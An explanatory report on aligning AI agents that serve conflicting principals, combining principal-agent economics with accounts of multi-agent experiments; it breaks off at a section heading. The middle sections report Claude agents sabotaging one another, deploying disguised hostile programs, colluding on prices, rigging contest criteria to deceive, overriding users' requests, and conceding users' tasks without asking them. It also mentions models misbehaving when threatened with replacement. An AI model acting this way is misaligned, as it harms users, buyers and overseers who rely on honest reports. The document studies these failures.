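# Aligning AI agents whose principals have conflicting aims in a shared environment

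## What are principals, agents and a shared environment?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It may edit code, buy and sell, fill in forms on websites or adjust machinery, often without a person approving each step. Agents with different principals increasingly work in the same place, as when two engineers' coding agents edit one repository, rival firms' agents bid in one market, or several residents' agents control one building. A shared environment is any set of machines, software, market or physical resource in which the actions of one principal's agent affect other principals. Often no single outcome can satisfy all the principals' aims. The subject of this report is what the agents should do in such cases, who should decide, and what rules the environment should have.

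Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the great majority of work on AI safety has dealt with a single AI system and, often only implicitly, a single human. This simple case is the place to begin because the vocabulary comes from it.

### One principal and one agent

Economists used the terms "principal" and "agent" long before there were AI agents. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people engage another to act for them and give that person some power to decide. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes use that power to make choices the principal would not have made. The principal can spend money on monitoring the agent, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, but some divergence nearly always remains. Jensen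 and Meckling call the combined cost of the monitoring, the guarantees and the remaining loss "agency costs".

This is the principal-agent problem, and differing aims are only part of it. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that, in the idealised economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent serve her even though they want different things. The problem arises when she lacks some of that knowledge. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) describe the two standard cases in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Hidden information ("adverse selection") is something the agent knows about itself before the principal engages it, as the seller of a used car knows whether the car is sound. Hidden action ("moral hazard") is something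 the agent does afterwards that the principal can't see.

Their example of hidden action involves a gold mine employee who can work hard or shirk. The employer sees only how much gold comes out. A good find is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500, and the chance of a good find is two-thirds with hard work and one-third with shirking. If the wage is the same either way, the employee shirks, the employer sets the wage at zero (the employee has nowhere else to go), and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. Now suppose the employer pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a bad one. Hard work raises the employee's chance of the bonus from one-third to two-thirds, so it is worth about $33 to an employee who cares only about average pay. If the employee would accept less than that for the extra effort, the employee works hard, and the employer's expected profit after the bonus rises to about $1,433.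 The employer still cannot see the effort, but has tied pay to the gold found, which depends partly on effort.

Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to AI agents. LaCroix argues that an AI agent, unlike an employee, has no values of its own. On this view, it pursues only what people programmed it to pursue, and it goes astray because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents develop goals that nobody assigned, and they cite simulated tests in which models misbehaved when threatened with replacement. Either way, the agent may do something its principal did not want, and she may not find out. The problem of hidden information is less disputed. An agent has read things its principal has not, its behavior is hard to predict from its billions of parameters, and its explanation for a decision may not match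 the reasoning that produced it.

With one principal and one agent, alignment is the problem of getting the agent to act according to its principal's values and preferences. Hammond and colleagues use this definition, which they call "thin". Some writers prefer a "thick" definition, in which an aligned system must also do what is good. The difference matters when the agent's actions affect other people, because an agent can be perfectly aligned with its principal in the thin sense and still harm others.

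### Three tenants and one thermostat

Suppose a building has one heating system that keeps every room at the same temperature. Of its three tenants, Ana wants 19 degrees, Ben wants 20 and Carla wants 24. The owner pays for the fuel and wants to burn as little as possible. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that answer to different principals. It lists similar conflicts, between residents' smart-home agents over heating and cooling, among the situations that current agent standards do not handle.

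The tenants might share a single agent, which collects their wishes and sets the thermostat. This agent has three principals who want different temperatures, so it cannot satisfy them all, and even a perfectly obedient agent would need some way to choose. It could put Carla first because she has lived there longest, or use the average of the three wishes, which is 21 degrees, or the middle one, which is 20. The tenants may also each try to influence the agent separately, a situation that economists model formally as common agency.

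Or each tenant might have her own agent, with all three agents able to change the same thermostat. No agent then has divided loyalties, but the tenants still disagree. Carla's agent sets 24 degrees, Ana's agent puts it back to 19 a minute later, and the boiler switches on and off all night. Game theorists can treat this as a delegation game, in which the principals choose agents and the agents then play against one another. Qian and colleagues describe the same problem in software. Alice's agent, which looks after security, repairs a fault in the way login tokens expire, while Bob's agent, which looks after code quality, reorganises the same files to remove duplication. The two sets of changes may conflict openly, or one may silently overwrite the other. The changes may also combine into code that looks plausible but is incoherent, which Qian and colleagues consider the worst case. Neither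 Alice nor Bob has authority over the other's agent, so neither can settle the conflict by giving an order.

The owner might also set rules, such as no setting above 21 degrees and no more than one change per flat per hour. These are environment rules, and they apply to every agent in the building, whoever it serves. The owner can enforce them because he controls the thermostat, which makes him the environment operator. He can do this without being any agent's principal, and whether the tenants share an agent or have one each. But he is not neutral, because a limit of 21 degrees saves him money. That limit also suits Ana and Ben but is too cold for Carla.

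Researchers differ on who counts as a principal. LaCroix uses the word broadly enough to include people whom a system merely affects, so Ben's elderly visitor could count as one. Qian and colleagues reserve it for those on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it is accountable, which excludes the visitor even though the cold affects her. It can also be unclear whether an owner is one principal or several. If the owner is a company, its directors may disagree about the fuel bill. Jensen and Meckling thought it seriously misleading to treat a firm as a person with intentions, since a firm is a web of contracts among people whose objectives conflict. In practice, we can usually treat a company as one principal as long as it gives its agent consistent instructions.

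### What the principals may be disagreeing about

Ana and Carla have incompatible goals because the building cannot be at 19 and 24 degrees at once. More fuel or better information will not change that. One of them has to give way, or the two have to make a bargain.

Competition for a limited resource is different. Ben might want the heating on in the mornings and Carla might want it on in the evenings, with neither minding what the other does. But the owner allows a fixed amount of fuel each month, which is enough for only the mornings or the evenings. More fuel or better insulation would end this dispute.

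The tenants may also agree on what they want but disagree about the facts. Suppose they all want 20 degrees. Ana's agent reads a sensor on the top floor, which shows 22, and turns the heating down. Carla's agent reads one by the front door, which shows 17, and turns it up. The thermostat goes up and down just as it did when the tenants wanted 19 and 24 degrees, but this time they could settle the conflict without anyone giving anything up, by agreeing on how to measure the temperature.

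The protocol that Qian and colleagues propose has a label for each of these cases, and others for problems such as overlapping edits and disputes over who has authority. The distinctions matter because the cases need different remedies. A sensor can settle whether the ground floor is at 17 degrees more reliably than a vote can, but better sensors won't reconcile Ana with Carla. Real disputes tend to mix these cases. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical earthquake after which agents for a charity, two governments and a commercial haulier arrange the delivery of medical aid. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the haulier wants to limit its costs. They also have to negotiate over the same airspace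 and routes. A setting like this, where aims partly overlap and partly clash, is called mixed-motive, and most dealings between people are of this kind. The tenants' dispute is too, since none of them wants the pipes to freeze.

### Equilibrium and Pareto improvement

Two ideas from economics help in judging how such disputes turn out. The first is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the thermostat follows the highest setting any agent enters. Carla's agent enters 24 degrees, Ana's agent opens all her windows, and the building settles at 20 with the boiler at full power. Ben is content with 20. Ana would like it cooler, but her windows are already fully open, and Carla can't make it warmer because the boiler is at its limit. This is an equilibrium, though an absurd one, since the boiler is heating a building with open windows.

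A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. Shutting the windows and turning the thermostat down to 20 degrees would be one here, because the tenants would have exactly the same temperature as before and the owner would pay far less. Both changes are needed, because if Ana's agent shuts the windows and Carla's agent leaves its setting alone, the building warms towards 24 degrees and Ana is worse off than before.

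An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Hammond and colleagues define conflict, in mixed-motive settings, as any outcome that falls short of that frontier. By this definition, Ana's disagreement with Carla is not yet a conflict, but the heat going out of the window is. The definition rules out waste and almost nothing else. If we consider only the tenants, every temperature between 19 and 24 degrees is on the frontier, provided no heat is being wasted, because any change within that range helps one tenant at another's expense. If we include the owner, even 17 degrees may be on the frontier, because warming the building to 19 would please all three tenants but he would have to pay for it. A possible Pareto improvement is therefore a reason to change something, but it doesn't settle how the benefits should be divided.

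### How the question entered AI research

The field's usual classification comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which sorts cases by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. The tenants' shared agent is a multi/single case. If each tenant had their own agent, the case would be multi/multi. The paper counts an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough to be modelled as one human from the AI system's perspective, but leaves open when an institution meets that condition.

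They were writing about human extinction, and they looked beyond the single/single case because they thought it would not last. Once somebody has a powerful AI system that does what they want, outsiders will try to get a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will have reason to build their own. Each step adds principals or agents. The paper left open whether ordinary human institutions could cope with the result. It cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned a class of ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, as a reason for hope. Its counterexample was the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, to which the trading algorithms of competing firms contributed. The paper concluded that it was wise to work on the multi/multi case in advance, and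 presented this as a value judgement rather than a forecast. That seems right, since two historical cases pointing in opposite directions could hardly support a forecast.

A 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues describes three ways in which groups of agents fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude. The researchers demonstrated the first kind of failure with two versions of GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on what they described as the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with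 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. Stronger models that can talk to each other should coordinate better, as the researchers expect. They do not expect the same improvement for conflict, because more capable agents may pursue clashing aims more effectively.

By the summer of 2026, interest in the question had spread well beyond the researchers who first raised it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) examined whether a population of agents can remain aligned as a whole when the agents must deal with one another to succeed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, set out a framework for organisations whose agents work across organisational boundaries. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported experiments in which groups of the company's Claude agents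 failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another.

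## What do agents do when they are given incompatible tasks on one system?

On 13 August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that closely resembles the tenants' quarrel over the thermostat. The researchers put a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. On three other virtual machines, they started three instances of one Claude model in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. They told one instance to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. One live backend could not satisfy all three instructions, and no instance knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model, with models ranging from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest, to Mythos 5.

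### How the sabotage escalated

Each agent was trying to put its own version into service, and the agents noticed that something was interfering with their work. The interference was not malicious, but every model soon took it for deliberate obstruction, and the agents began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others. This kind of misreading tends to confirm itself, because an agent that retaliates against an imagined saboteur makes the other agent's mistaken suspicion of sabotage correct.

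The sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on. Agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and released malicious software that copied itself. They also hid what they were doing. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass off its Rust version as the TypeScript one, and an Opus 4.8 agent disguised a hostile program as routine monitoring. The word "paranoid" in TechRadar's headline, *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, is only half right, because someone really was undoing each agent's work, though the agents were wrong about the motive.

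Some agents escalated without making that mistake. One Mythos Preview agent, which had administrator rights, considered shutting the other two out of the system. In its written reasoning, it called this very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the live system unusable. The agent did not seem to think it was under attack. It was looking for a way to end the fight, and shutting the others out was the quickest.

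### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed; and unsettled after four hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, the only exact share Anthropic gives. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic also reports that agents asked for a human to intervene in many of the runs that ended well, but doesn't say how many.

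The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace, and Anthropic counted these as truces. Truces did not consistently become more common as models became more capable. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the outcome chart, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that a model better at carrying out tasks may simply use force sooner.

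In the runs that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They had no built-in way to tell each other this, so many left messages in the notes that accompany code changes or in text files on the shared machine. They apologised, removed their malicious code and explained the conflict. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. Anthropic suspects that it matters whether agents can consider how the others see the situation, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do, and whether they can judge when to stop and hand an ambiguous decision to a person.

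But a truce among agents can still fail their principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest: each would write its version, and the fastest would take over the backend. The Rust agent proposed criteria that looked neutral but that it expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the migrations their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique of the experiment, objects that two of the three users lost their migrations in a deal they took no part in. The objection seems sound. The contest stopped a wasteful fight, and the losing users might even have accepted it, but nobody asked them. An agent can also end the fight by stopping and referring the question to a person, which avoids conceding something its principal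 never authorised it to concede.

### Pricing games and similar choices

In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents also had competing aims, but they cooperated too readily. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, resold it and tried to maximise their own profits. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If every seller pays 10 and charges 15, any one of them can win all the customers by charging 14.99. In a single round, this undercutting drives the price down to about 10. Over many rounds, the sellers can keep the price high because each knows that the others may retaliate if it undercuts them.

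When the agents had a private channel, they used it to collude. In the first round, one wrote that a price war would hurt everyone's margin, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because fierce competition would also lead sellers to identical prices, close to cost, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

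A simulation by the AI security company Andon Labs, in which agents ran competing vending machines at one location, produced a similar result. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude organised a price-fixing cartel and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. In both tests the agents served their own principals well, at least in terms of profit, but harmed the buyers, who were not any agent's principals.

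Anthropic also found that agents built on one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop repeatedly submitted stories called "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When one group of agents was asked to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself.

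These coincidences are harmless, but the same tendency can cause harm in a shared system. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment, even though they could talk to one another. This lowered everyone's score. Every run of the migration experiment used three copies of one model, which may have made the fights worse, because if one copy tended to read interference as an attack, the other two probably did too. The similarity may also have helped the copies find a settlement they could all accept. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to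 vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models.

### Groups with a common goal

The agents may have fought mainly because they are bad at working together, not because their tasks were incompatible. The remaining experiments in Anthropic's post help test this explanation, because the agents in them had the same goal.

In the most successful case, 45 Mythos Preview agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The agents in the group hardly depended on one another's work,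 so one agent's mistake did little harm to the others' work.

Groups did worse when their members depended on one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether the agents formed their own teams, followed prescribed roles or took orders from an agent appointed as chief executive. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

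Agents also had trouble pooling what they knew. In one test, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Newer models were better at a related task, in which an agent relied on four sources and had to notice, without warning, that one was lying. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* suggests a harder version with 30 to 50 sources, a growing share of which collude on a false story.

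Other researchers have found the same weakness. In January 2026, *CooperBench* reported that coding agents performed much worse together than a single agent with the same total workload. Large teams have since done better. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Poor teamwork is probably part of the explanation for the migration fights, but it is unlikely to be all of it, because the agents that failed to build a good game abandoned their conflicting changes, and Anthropic describes no sabotage among them.

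### From the laboratory to real deployments

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the migration experiment, and it would be hard to repeat exactly. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the company released no code and no formal paper, and tested only Claude models. The researchers also assigned the contradictory tasks themselves and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination that the critique describes as rare in normal use, though it gives no figures. Even so, it is right to conclude that the experiment can show how a conflict develops once it has started, but that the 98% and the other rates do not measure how often such conflicts happen. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but does not describe the case.

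In the best-known real incidents, agents worked together against outsiders rather than sabotaging each other over their principals' conflicting aims. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three from the past year. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In the third, a hacking group split an attack among many agents so that safeguards would not catch it. These incidents support the foundation's broader point that agents which are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues share this concern in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*.

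### Dispositions, missing information or excessive permissions?

The migration fights might show that the models have bad dispositions, that the agents lacked information about one another, or that they had too much power over the system. A company can address the first problem by retraining the model, the second by telling its agents more about one another, and the third by limiting what they can do.

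The best evidence that dispositions matter is that different models behaved differently in the same setting. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 had the same task and knew equally little about the other agents, yet Sonnet 4.6 mostly kept fighting and Mythos 5 almost always made peace. Missing information also does not explain why a Mythos Preview agent considered locking out other agents it thought of as colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 adds that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of its internal workings indicate that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Fable 5, the public version, uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

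However, a model's disposition in one setting may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how much apparent concern five models from different companies showed for other AI models. Opus 4.8 showed the most concern across seven settings, and more towards its own model family than towards others. Yet in the migration experiment, Opus 4.8 agents deployed disguised hostile programs against copies of themselves. Concern for another model's welfare differs from respect for its work, but few people would have predicted the sabotage from the welfare results alone.

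In the closest follow-up, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents for several simulated users shared a resource and knew about one another from the start. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The agents could message one another, and each could stop or shrink anyone's jobs. Claude Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another agent's job without consent, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average. For the GPT and Qwen models, the averages ranged from 3.9 to 7.1. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and its judgements were not checked against human ones. Still, all the agents had similar information and the same powers, so differences this large are probably due to the models themselves. The group usually scored higher in runs with this interference than in runs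 of the same scenario without it, presumably because stopping a less important job freed budget for a more important one.

The same study also contains evidence that the information an agent has affects whether it overrides a user's request. In another setting, agents shared a group food order or a travel booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Opus 5 agents, which had never interfered with another agent's computing job without consent, made at least one change that overrode the request in 72% of these runs. Often the agent that placed the order had not seen the request. Across four models, someone had sent the request to that agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but it had reached the agent's working context in only 47 to 67%.

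Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed runs, making one change at a time. Repeating an Opus 5 run unchanged rescued the request 45.5% of the time. Giving only one lead agent permission to place the order rescued it 47.4% of the time, and blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued it 73.1% of the time. For this kind of failure, unread messages mattered much more than who had permission to order. The same may not hold for the migration fights, where the tasks left much less room for compromise and the agents' permissions let them do far more damage.

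Narrower permissions would probably have made the migration fights less severe, but would not have prevented them. Without administrator rights, the agents could not have locked one another out so easily. But all three agents' jobs required permission to change the backend, and that was enough for them to keep overwriting one another's work.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by keeping the migration task and varying what the agents know and what they can change. In half the runs, researchers would tell each agent at the start that two colleagues' agents had instructions to use other languages. Within each half, some agents would have administrator rights and others could change only the backend. If the informed agents hardly ever sabotaged one another, even with full rights, ignorance was the main cause. If they still did, and the agents with fewer rights tried to get around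 their limits, the models' dispositions would be more to blame. The researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes. They would need all four combinations because the causes may interact. For example, informed agents might behave well until they have the power to win outright.

It would help to add runs in which no other agents are present and a harmless scheduled program keeps restoring the Python version. An agent that blamed a saboteur in those runs would be too quick to see hostility, whatever it knew about its colleagues. A person should also be available to answer requests for help, since Anthropic does not report whether anyone replied to the agents that asked.

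## What does economics predict when several principals influence one agent?

Each agent in Anthropic's migration experiment had one principal. Economists use a model called common agency to study an agent with several principals. The standard version comes from Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986). Their example is several levels of government taxing one firm. Each government wants revenue and also wants to change what the firm does, perhaps to make it pollute less, but none can watch the firm directly.

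An agent can acquire several principals in two ways. In delegated common agency, the principals choose to hand decisions to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through one broker. This is common in business. Bernheim and Whinston cite a 1972 census in which agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of America's $695 billion in wholesale trade. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already has the power to decide, and the people its decisions affect try to influence it. Examples include the taxed firm and a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and finance departments.

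In practice, an agent can refuse individual principals under delegated agency but not under intrinsic agency. A broker can drop one manufacturer and keep the rest, but a firm can't accept the state's tax rules and decline the federal ones. The tenants' heating agent would fall under delegated agency if each tenant signed up for it separately, and under intrinsic agency if the owner installed it and the tenants couldn't opt out.

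### Rewards for an action nobody sees

In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal first announces a schedule of rewards without consulting the others. The schedule sets a payment, possibly negative, for each possible outcome. The agent looks at all the schedules and either chooses an action or declines to take part. The action and chance together determine the outcome, which everyone sees, but only the agent knows which action it took. The principals then pay according to their schedules. They care only about their average profit, while the agent may also dislike risk.

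Models assume that the agent cares only about the total it will receive for each outcome, not about who pays it. Most of the results follow from this assumption, because it means any principal can undo what the others have offered. If the others together promise 5 for a good outcome and one principal wants a total of 8, she adds 3. If she wants a total of 2, she charges the agent 3. In equilibrium, therefore, no principal wants to change the total, even though the principals want different things from the agent.

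Bernheim and Whinston show that the principals in effect make side payments to one another through the rewards they offer the agent. Each principal passes an equal share of her gains and losses to every other, so they all have the same stake in the result. With three principals, each has a third of the combined gain.

The first result is that, whatever action the agent takes in equilibrium, the principals' total reward is the cheapest one that would get the agent to take it. If a cheaper total existed, any principal could switch to it by changing only her own offer, and she would keep the savings.

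The second result is less encouraging, because the action itself is usually the wrong one. The right comparison is with the second best, which is what the principals could achieve by cooperating, given that they still can't see the action. Bernheim and Whinston prove that independent principals reach it when hidden action would cost cooperating principals nothing. This happens in three cases:

- The action that the principals jointly want is also the one the agent finds easiest.
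- The agent has no preference between actions.
- The agent does not mind risk.

Outside these cases, independent principals fail to reach the second best if the agent can adjust its action in small steps. If the agent has only a few possible actions, and one is much better for the principals than the rest, they may still get the agent to choose it.

When the agent is choosing how hard to work, it usually works too little. To get more effort, a principal has to tie more of the agent's reward to an uncertain outcome and compensate the agent for all of the added risk. But she keeps only her share of the gain, so she offers too weak an incentive, as do the other principals. Bernheim and Whinston suggest two institutional remedies, each of which brings in an extra party. In their model, each principal gets at least what she would have had if the agent had walked away, but the rest of the division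 is undetermined.

### The loss in numbers

A simpler model shows how large the loss can be. The agent chooses a level of effort, everyone sees a noisy measure of it, and each principal pays a constant rate per unit of measured output, plus or minus a fixed fee. Economists associate this model with Avinash Dixit, who used it in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) and other work to explain why incentives in government are usually weak. Bentz (1999), in *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, traces the central result to an unpublished 1988 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which had two principals. Dixit extended the result to any number of principals.

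Let B be what one more unit of effort is worth to all the principals together. Let k be the product of the agent's risk aversion, the variance of the noise in the measure, and how steeply the cost of effort rises. The larger k is, the more it costs to motivate the agent through the noisy measure. k is zero if the measure is exact or the agent does not mind risk.

Suppose the principals cooperate and pay a total rate of R. At the margin, another unit of effort costs the agent R in toil and kR in extra risk, and the principals have to cover both. They should raise the rate until these costs equal the benefit, so that B = R + kR, which gives

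R = B / (1 + k).

Now suppose that they act separately. A principal to whom a unit of effort is worth b will raise her own rate until that rate, plus the cost of the extra risk, equals b. Her offer is therefore b − kR. Each of the J principals subtracts kR in this way, so the offers add up to R = B − JkR, or

R = B / (1 + Jk).

The formula for the total reward differs from the single-principal formula only in including J, the number of principals. As Bentz puts it, the principals set the total reward as if the agent's risk aversion had grown in proportion to their number.

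If three principals each gain 4 from a unit of effort, B is 12. With k equal to 1, they would pay a total rate of 6 if they cooperated, but only 3 if they acted separately, with each offering 1. None would offer more, because another unit of effort would bring her 4 and cost her 4, made up of 1 at her current rate and 3 to compensate the agent for risk. For the three together, the same unit would be worth 12 and cost only 6.

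If each unit added to the rate brings one more unit of effort, the total gain, after the costs of effort and risk, is 36 when the principals cooperate and 27 when they don't. It would be 72 if they could see the effort and pay for it directly. In this example, the principals lose four times as much from being unable to see the agent's effort as from failing to cooperate.

The principals in that example all wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that there are two principals, and a unit of effort is worth 10 to one and −6 to the other. The combined benefit is 4, so with k still at 1 they would agree on a total rate of 2 if they cooperated. If they act separately, their rates add up to about 1.33. The first offers the agent about 8.67 per unit and the second charges it about 7.33, so the two offers nearly cancel. If the values were 10 and −10, the offers would cancel completely and the agent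 would make no effort, which is also what the principals would choose together.

In this model, the loss depends on the number of principals and their combined benefit, not on how much they disagree. Two principals who each gained 2 from a unit of effort would also have a combined benefit of 4, so they would end up with the same total rate of 1.33 and the same loss. Disagreement makes the payments larger, but the payments only transfer money between the parties.

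This conclusion holds only if the agent can pay as well as be paid, because the second principal charges the agent. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort) studies lobby groups trying to influence a policy-maker, whose hidden effort makes a reform more likely. If the groups can offer anything they like, the result is efficient, but only because the policy-maker pays a group that the reform hurts. If the groups can't charge the policy-maker, their contributions no longer reflect what they want.

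The outcome also depends on what each principal can see. The formula with J assumes that every principal can reward or punish every result. Bentz also describes a version in which the agent has two tasks and each principal sees the result of only one. If work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, and the noise in the two measures is unrelated, having two principals does no extra harm. If work on one task makes the other harder, the principals compete for the agent's effort, and the incentives become stronger than they would be if the principals cooperated.

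Carrasco (2010), in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, finds a benefit in this kind of rivalry. In his model, a firm runs two public projects and can invest beforehand to get better at running them. A single regulator would take much of the gain from that investment, so the firm invests too little. With a separate regulator for each project, the firm has stronger incentives to cut costs and keeps more of the gain, so it invests more. Agents with several principals therefore do not always face the weak incentives that Dixit described.

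### Bidding for a decision that everyone can see

In many conflicts, the principals can see what the agent does but disagree about which option it should pick. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models this as an auction. Each principal gives the agent a menu stating what she will pay for each option. The agent picks the option that is best for it given all the menus, and each principal pays what she promised for that option.

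Suppose an agent can choose option P or Q and does not care which. Principal A gains 10 from P, while principals B and C gain 6 and 3 from Q. B and C offer the agent their full gains for Q, so A has to offer 9 for P. The agent takes A's offer (a cent more would break the tie), and A is left with a gain of 1. If A offered only 7, C could add a little over 1 to B's 6 and get Q, which is worth 3 to her. The outcome is efficient, since P is worth 10 in total and Q only 9. The agent collects 9 because the principals disagree, and would have collected almost nothing if B and C had been indifferent.

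Bernheim and Whinston call this kind of equilibrium "truthful". A principal's menu is truthful if her offers for any two options differ by exactly as much as the options differ in value to her, except that no offer goes below zero. When all the menus are truthful, an agent acting in its own interest chooses the option with the highest total value. Bernheim and Whinston also prove that a truthful equilibrium always exists and that a principal never loses by offering a truthful menu, whatever the others do.

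Other equilibria can be wasteful, however. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's examples, two bidders want an object that the seller can split into two pieces. The first bidder values the pieces at 6 and 5 and the whole at 8, while the second values them at 5 and 6 and the whole at 7. Giving each bidder the piece it prefers would create a total value of 12. But if both bid 7 for the whole and nothing for the pieces, the first bidder gets everything and the total value is only 8. Neither bidder can do better alone, because a bid for one piece is useless unless somebody bids for the other. Bernheim and Whinston argue that bidders who can talk to each other would avoid this outcome, since both would gain by switching to the truthful equilibrium, where each gets the piece it prefers and they pay 3 between them.

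The auction is also efficient only in a narrow sense, because it adds up what principals are able and willing to pay. Bernheim and Whinston consider principals who face different costs of rewarding the agent. Suppose C's rewards are worth twice as much to the agent as they cost her. B and C can now make Q worth up to 12 to the agent (6 from B and twice 3 from C), while A can make P worth no more than 10. The agent chooses Q because C can reward it at a lower cost, although the principals' values have not changed and P is still worth more to them in total.

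All of this assumes that every principal knows what each option is worth to the others and to the agent. Martimort and Stole (2024), in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information*, relax this assumption by giving the agent preferences that the principals can't observe. In one of their examples, a legislator with a hidden bias towards one of two interest groups divides a budget between them. If the groups knew the bias, they would compete hard and the division would be efficient. When they don't, each group tries to avoid overpaying a legislator who was already on its side, and so makes less effort to win one who leans the other way. More of the budget then goes to the group the legislator favours. Competition is weaker, and the legislator collects less from both groups.

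### Why the principals cannot just ask

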